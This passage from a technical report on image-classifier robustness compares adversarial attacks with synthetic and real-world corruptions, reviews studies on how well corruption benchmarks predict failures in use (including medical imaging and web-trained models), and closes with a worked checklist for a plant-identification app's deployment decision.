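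However, accuracy under attack counts all test images, while the noise score counts only those that the network classified correctly before noise was added. The noise score therefore favours networks with low ordinary accuracy, because it leaves out the images they already got wrong. Multiplying it by ordinary accuracy puts both scores on the same basis. The table shows the adjusted noise scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03, 0.08 or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest noise level is close to 8/255.

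| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR (attacks chosen from large error regions) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

In the published scores, the network trained on PGD attacks beats the ordinary one at every noise level (99.6% to 97.6% at the lowest). On the common basis, it is nine percentage points worse than the ordinary network at the lowest level and clearly better only under stronger noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise did at least as well as the PGD-trained one at all three levels, scoring 92.8%, 89.8% and 79.6%. Adversarial training therefore does help against stronger random noise, but simple noise training can match that benefit when robustness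 to attacks is not also needed.

*PRBench* also shows why both tests need photographs left out of training. Under a 20-step attack, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate on its training images than on test images. The benchmark's random changes are all pixel noise, so its results can't show how adversarial training affects robustness to crops, fog or rotation.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, July 2026) applies the benchmark's approach to naturalistic changes. It tests a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a dataset of small bowel tissue images in nine classes, 7,180 of which are for testing. The ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on unaltered images.

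| Probability of a correct answer | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Changed saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Motion blur was by far the most harmful of these changes for both networks. The ResNet-50's advantage of five or six points under defocus and brightening disappeared under the other three changes. It's unclear what the 40% means in practice, because the paper doesn't report the blur length or whether pathologists could still classify the images. The paper describes worst-case attacks as less representative of medical practice, which is plausible. But the study didn't include any, so its results can't show whether the networks' sensitivity to blur is related to their sensitivity to attacks.

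### What the errors reveal about causes

An attack can expose patterns that predict the label but that people don't see. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, describe such "non-robust features" as highly predictive yet meaningless to humans. Yin and colleagues showed that such patterns exist by training a network on ImageNet photographs stripped of everything except the finest detail. The images looked almost blank, but the network still reached 50% accuracy.

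An attack can succeed even if the classifier doesn't rely on such patterns, because tiny changes to many pixels can also add up in directions that carry no information about the label. Testing the classifier on photographs with the fine detail removed gives more direct evidence. If its accuracy drops sharply while people still recognize the objects, it depends on that detail.

Naturalistic tests are better at revealing reliance on cues that people can see but wouldn't use alone. Errors after a small shift suggest reliance on position, errors after a hue change suggest reliance on colour, and errors on a new background suggest reliance on the background. Errors under mild blur can suggest reliance on texture. In experiments by Laugros and colleagues, colour changes reduced the ordinary network's performance most, with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.94 for rotation. Adversarial training lowered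 the colour score further, to between 0.61 and 0.69. One possible reason is that tiny pixel changes can't easily alter colour over a large area, so a network trained to resist such changes may rely on colour more.

Augmentation can affect the two kinds of cue differently. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested five augmentation methods on CIFAR images at ten frequencies of use. Newer methods that earlier papers had credited with improving resistance to attacks did so only when combined with ordinary flips and rotations, and reduced resistance when used alone. A developer who adds augmentation to fix a naturalistic weakness should therefore repeat the adversarial test.

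### Why a crop or blur can undo an attack

A photograph altered to fool a classifier will often get the right label again after a slight crop, blur or shift. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* that attacks, like networks, can be sensitive to shifts and rotations.

In the linear example from the start of the report, an attack works because every change has the same sign as its weight. If the attacked image moves by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If neighbouring weights had unrelated signs, most contributions would cancel, as they do for random noise, and the attack's effect on a colour image 224 pixels wide would be about 388 times smaller. Real networks respond similarly at neighbouring positions, so the shift weakens the attack less, but it still disrupts the alignment.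 Blur averages neighbouring changes of opposite sign, and diffusion resampling covers the changes with noise before it redraws the details.

None of this makes the classifier secure, because an attacker who knows about the extra step can include it in the calculation. If the system applies a random crop or blur $t$ before classifying, the attacker averages the gradient over $K$ random draws:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(t_k(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

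This takes $K$ times as much computation per step, but the resulting change works for most crops instead of one. If a step such as JPEG compression has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. Several groups had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes fine detail. Yin and colleagues explain that we shouldn't expect this to work, because the ordinary network was vulnerable at almost every frequency and an attacker can use the lower ones.

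Such a filter also lowers accuracy in ordinary use. When Yin and colleagues put one that removes high frequencies in front of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on unaltered images and from 90% to 82% on foggy ones. The tester should always attack the complete system, including its resizing, cropping and filtering. Attacking the network alone and then blurring the images measures only how well an attack works after a step it wasn't designed for.

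### Interpreting the four outcomes

The tester needs to define "sensitive" before the test. For the naturalistic part, it can mean an error rate too high for the application. For the attack, the tester can compare the classifier with an ordinary network of the same architecture at a low perturbation limit such as 1/255, because almost every ordinary network fails at 8/255.

| Naturalistic changes | Attack | Likely explanation | Next diagnostic step |
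|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | Little augmentation in training, or many uncertain predictions | Check whether the same photographs fail both tests, then compare errors under noise and blur with those under fog and contrast |
| Not sensitive | Sensitive | Broad augmentation without adversarial training | Find out whether anyone can alter the pixels the system receives. If so, attack the complete system |
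| Sensitive | Not sensitive | Adversarial training, or an attack that failed | Check the attack for zero gradients and disagreement between methods, then test fog, contrast, colour and rotation separately |
| Not sensitive | Not sensitive | A robust classifier, a failed attack or changes that were too mild | Check the attack, raise the severity while people can still name the object, and try an unrelated family of changes |

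## Checking whether the test predicts failures in use

A classifier that fails on 15% of altered photographs may fail on 5% or 40% of the photographs its users take. To find out how well a test predicts real failures, the tester has to run the same classifiers on the altered images and on unaltered photographs taken under the conditions the alterations imitate.

### Comparing altered and real photographs

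Suppose the test adds artificial snow. The tester needs ordinary photographs, the same photographs with snow added, and photographs taken in real snow. For each classifier $f$, the two changes in accuracy are

$$\Delta_{\text{test}}(f)=A_{\text{altered}}(f)-A_{\text{ordinary}}(f),\qquad \Delta_{\text{real}}(f)=A_{\text{real}}(f)-A_{\text{ordinary}}(f)$$

The real photographs should show the same classes in the same proportions as the ordinary ones. If the snowy set contains more huskies, and the classifiers often confuse huskies with malamutes, the tester will wrongly attribute the extra errors to the snow.

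The changes measured in the test and in use can agree in direction, in size and in how they rank the classifiers. Suppose three classifiers lose 1, 2 and 3 points in the test and 10, 20 and 30 points in real snow. The directions and rankings agree and the correlation is 1, but the test understates the loss by 18 points on average. It would help someone choose among the three classifiers but give a badly wrong estimate of how often the chosen one will fail. Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings can also change with severity, so the comparison should cover several levels.

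A few classifiers aren't enough to estimate a correlation reliably. With five independent classifiers, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. With 20, the interval is 0.76 to 0.96. Five versions of one architecture provide less evidence than five unrelated networks.

### Effective robustness

Many studies correlate accuracy on altered images with accuracy on real images that have natural changes, but differences in clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary photographs) can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose four classifiers have clean accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If artificial snow lowers each accuracy by 10 points and real snow lowers each by 20, the two sets of accuracies correlate perfectly. But the artificial snow test adds nothing, because the clean accuracies already rank the classifiers in the same order.

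Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, addressed this by asking how much better a classifier does than its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They took networks trained without any special method for robustness and fitted a line $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance from that line:

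$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

They fitted the line to the logarithm of the odds, $\log\big(A/(1-A)\big)$. If the fit shows that a shift halves the odds of a correct answer, a typical network with 80% clean accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) should score 66.7% on the shifted images, and one with 90% (9 to 1) should score 81.8%. The first loses 13.3 points and the second only 8.2, though both are exactly as robust as the fit predicts. Subtracting clean accuracy is therefore not a sufficient correction.

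Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted images, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. Relative to the line above, the first has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and the second has −5.8, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

A method can raise effective robustness and still lower a classifier's accuracy on shifted data, if it reduces clean accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a network's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. For example, adversarially trained networks averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but among ResNet-50 networks their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

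### The dispute of 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, about a billion predictions in all. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions and several gradient attacks. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

Among ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounded to 1.00) and on ObjectNet very well (0.95). Synthetic tests added little to this prediction, since effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. In the best case it reduced the drop in accuracy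 on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against synthetic tests than they seem. When clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation, a synthetic test has very little left to predict. ImageNetV2 also repeats the original collection procedure, so there is no particular reason to expect its pictures to be blurrier or foggier. Taori and colleagues found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across all corruptions, though training on those corruptions didn't produce the robustness they predicted.

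Their collection also included ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while for more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A set chosen using one classifier's errors is a poor standard for validating a test, even if every picture is real.

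In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied with shifts closer to the synthetic ones. They collected 1,000 blurred Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes and found that every approach that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blur. Some of that agreement may come from higher accuracy on clean images, since larger networks and extra training data usually improve that too.

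Their results on the renditions in ImageNet-R are harder to dismiss. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the training of a ResNet-50 reduced its error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs barely changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after). Taori and colleagues agree on this set, where they measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same method.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts that synthetic training didn't help with. They trained networks to recognize types of shop from Google Street View pictures taken in North America in 2019.

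| Error rate | Same conditions | Older camera | Taken in 2017 | Taken in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

French shopfronts look different from American ones, and blurring or recolouring a photo of an American pharmacy would not make it look French. The two studies are compatible if the question is narrowed to particular kinds of change. A blur test can indicate how a network will handle real blur, but an average over many corruptions is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar objects and places.

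### What web-trained models changed

Most networks in that dispute were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are fairly clean. CLIP-type models, which are trained on web images, rose well above the line for ImageNet networks on several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the gain to the kind of training data rather than its quantity, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

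One explanation is that the models had already seen pictures like the "shifted" ones in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on different selections of web images. On ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, a model trained on natural images performed much more like an ImageNet network than a model trained on renditions did. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) adjusts the baseline by using several ordinary test sets, chosen to reflect the different training data. On that measure, CLIP models had no advantage over standard classifiers. The method requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be used on commercial models whose training data is secret.

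Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, extend the argument to corruptions. They contend that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar images for models trained on web collections such as LAION, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They give three kinds of evidence:

- They easily found LAION pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C.
- Modern models scored almost uniformly well on ImageNet-C but varied widely on their own benchmark.
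- The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, compared with about 70 between LAION and their benchmark.

That benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines and covering it with stickers. The second piece of evidence is the weakest, because Li and colleagues set the top level of each distortion so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess, and low scores partly reflect that choice. The distorted pictures still contain usable information, since training one model on the distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%.

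They also tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three.

A test can still inform a deployment decision if the model has trained on similar images. If users will send blurred pictures, the developer needs the error rate on blurred pictures, whether the model handles them through general skill or because it saw many in training. Models can still make errors on familiar changes, as Liu and colleagues found with glass blur. Familiarity matters when the developer wants to use results on blur to predict how the model will handle something else. LAION-C is better suited to that purpose, but error rates on its mosaics and stickers are little help in predicting how often a phone app will fail.

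### Changing the scanner in a medical image

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether generated images predict the effects of real changes. The team, from Imperial College London, generated "counterfactual" X-rays to show how a patient's image would have looked if it had been taken on another manufacturer's scanner, or if the patient's recorded sex had been different. They then checked whether classifiers reacted to these images as they did to real ones.

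Their generator is a hierarchical variational autoencoder, not a diffusion model. It first encodes an image as hidden variables that should capture the patient's anatomy. It then changes the scanner label and generates the image again from the same hidden variables. The training data included scanner type and, for the X-rays, recorded sex, but no diagnoses.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each with three random seeds, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or to classify mammograms into four categories of breast density. For the X-ray scanner test, they trained nine classifiers on Philips images and nine on images from the manufacturer IDC, then tested each on images from the other manufacturer. They matched the real X-rays to the originals by age group and share of pneumonia cases, and the real mammograms by density category. The generated sets had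 the same size and mix of labels as the real ones.

For comparison, they changed the original images' gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur, each at one fixed strength. The table shows how well the change in performance on generated images matched the change on real ones.

| Shift | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Kendall correlation, generated images | Right direction |
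|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | 96% |

For the X-ray scanners, predicting whether performance would rise or fall was a demanding test, because it fell on Philips images but rose on IDC images. Tests with generated images reproduced both the drop and the improvement, while tests with simple image changes missed the improvement.

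The generated images predicted what a change of scanner would do, but there is no sign that they could rank classifiers on the same scanner. The 18 results behind the correlation of 0.93 form two groups of nine, one for each direction. A test that put the two groups in the right order but ordered the classifiers within each group at random would have an expected Kendall correlation of 0.53, and the actual Kendall correlation was 0.49. The correlation of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that the test can pick the best classifier for a new scanner.

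The results are more mixed for the size of the changes. Stammel and colleagues measured X-ray performance by average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks pneumonia cases above the rest, and mammogram performance by AUC. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

| Images moved to | Mean error, generated images | Mean error, best simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Philips X-ray scanner | 0.017 | 0.041 |
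| IDC X-ray scanner | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Senograph 2000D mammography scanner | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The last column makes the simple changes look better than they would in practice, since it takes the best of five for each row and nobody would know in advance which one that was. Even so, the generated mammograms were barely better for the Senograph 2000D, and they clearly underestimated the drop. When scanner and sex changed together, the generated images had the smallest error in all four combinations. The largest gap was for women X-rayed on IDC scanners, with an error of 0.032 against 0.083, but that real sample had only 65 pneumonia cases.

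The main practical limit is that the generator had already learned from images taken on the target scanners. A hospital could use the method for a new scanner with few diagnosed images, but only if it had already collected plenty of images from that scanner. The pooled results also share architectures, training procedures and test patients, so they aren't independent, and the researchers rightly give no significance tests. Changing the recorded sex may also change things associated with it, such as how staff took the image. Radiologists have yet to judge how realistic the generated images are.

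The simple changes were also at a disadvantage because the classifiers had already been trained on similar images, made with colour jitter and blur. Changes of a different strength might have predicted failures better. The results show that five common settings were poor predictors, but they don't rule out that another simple test could work.

### Corruptions against real weather and real cameras

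*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard corruptions with photographs of streets in bad weather and at night. It tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. Each correlation in the table is across models.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
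| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Their conclusion that researchers no longer need to collect real images of such shifts goes too far, because they correlated raw scores, and a model that segments clear streets well will probably do better in both real and artificial snow. The individual rows are more useful. Artificial frost tracked real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is not a reliable guide to what it predicts. The result for night was poor because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

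Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, did take clean accuracy into account. They used 44 classifiers and two sets of ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed with a camera, one from a screen and one from prints. They first predicted each classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from its clean accuracy, then added its results on synthetic corruptions to the prediction.

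| Average prediction error, in points | Clean accuracy only | With synthetic results |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed from a screen | 4.87 | 2.69 |
| Photographed from prints | 6.62 | 3.03 |

Synthetic tests therefore provide information that clean accuracy lacks. However, these figures cover only mild conditions, under which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. The prediction formula was also fitted to the real results of other classifiers, so a tester needs some real results before using it.

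Wei and colleagues then tried to predict which individual pictures would fail. For each picture that a classifier got right, they averaged the probability it gave the correct class over 18 corrupted copies. Photographing the lowest-scoring 20% again found 67% of the failures from screens and 45% of those from prints. Choosing the 20% by confidence on the clean picture instead found 58% and 36%. Under the harshest print conditions, the scores from corrupted copies were hardly better than chance.

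#### When the real photographs are unrepresentative

Using a camera doesn't automatically make a benchmark realistic. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), ImageNet-ES consists of photographs of a monitor, while ImageNet-ES Diverse consists of photographs of printed pictures, taken under varied lighting with automatic exposure and 27 manual settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs, to test Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the classifier.

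In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed and photographed 20 of those pictures again in four ways, then compared average accuracy over 12 model configurations.

| Version | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
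| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Changing the print size alone shifted accuracy by more than 25 points, and Lens lost its advantage in all four new versions. Lens also had no advantage in a pilot with four physical objects (scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog), where it scored 51.4% and automatic exposure scored 62.5%. These results come from only twenty pictures and four objects. It is also unclear why they differ from the results on the released set, because the cameras, lights and printing were all different.

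Wei and colleagues used the released prints, so their print results may partly reflect how well corruptions predict the effects of one printing procedure. For a product, a few hundred photographs from the product's own users are a better standard than thousands of photographs of prints.

### From test results to a deployment decision

The developer of the app that names garden plants will release it if it gets no more than 10% of users' photographs wrong. The figures below are invented.

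1. **List the expected changes.** The four sources used by Becker and colleagues (environment, sensor and optics, processing, and transfer) make a good checklist. Add changes in the subject itself, such as plants from another region, which no blur or colour test covers.
2. **Estimate how often each occurs.** Pictures from a trial with users are the best evidence. Sort them into groups that don't overlap, so that a dim and blurred picture counts once.
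3. **Run the naturalistic test** at strengths that match those pictures, and have people check the labels.
4. **Weight the error rates.** If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of photographs and has an error rate $e_i$, the overall rate is $R=\sum_i w_i e_i$.
5. **Validate on real photographs.** Take a random sample within each condition and have people who know the plants label it. Include enough ordinary photographs, because their large share gives them a large influence on the total.

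| Condition | Share of photographs | Error rate in the test | Error rate on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 6% | 7% |
| Tilted or badly framed | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Dim light | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Motion blur | 6% | 25% | 24% |
| Wet lens | 2% | 35% | 40% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

An unweighted average of the test results would have been 18.6%, twice the weighted figure. The weighted test result is just within the developer's limit, but the 11.3% measured on real photographs is above it. With 400 ordinary photographs and 100 from each of the other conditions, the margin of error on the 11.3% is about 2.2 points, so the true rate could still be below 10%.

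Most of the disagreement comes from dim light. The test may have darkened the pictures without adding the noise that a phone's sensor produces in the dark. The developer can correct the test and use it for later versions, or have the app ask for a better-lit picture. If asking brought the error rate on dim photographs down to the ordinary 7%, the overall error rate would fall to about 9.0%. The developer would need new photographs to confirm this.

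When taking new photographs is expensive, a developer could use the corruption scores of Wei and colleagues to find failures quickly by choosing photographs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The estimate of $R$ must exclude these photographs because they would overrepresent failures.

6. **Monitor the conditions after release.** Exposure times and tilt readings, where users agree to share them, show how the mix is changing without anyone labelling a picture. If dim photographs rise from 10% to 25% in winter at the expense of ordinary ones, the expected error rate rises from 11.3% to 14.8%.
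7. **Keep labelling a random sample.** With 200 photographs a month and an error rate of 11%, the monthly margin is about 4.3 points. One bad month proves little, so combine several months before concluding that a small change is real.
8. **Repeat the test and the real sample** when the classifier changes, when a new phone camera becomes common or when the app opens in a new region. Decide before release what error rate will lead to a correction or a withdrawal.
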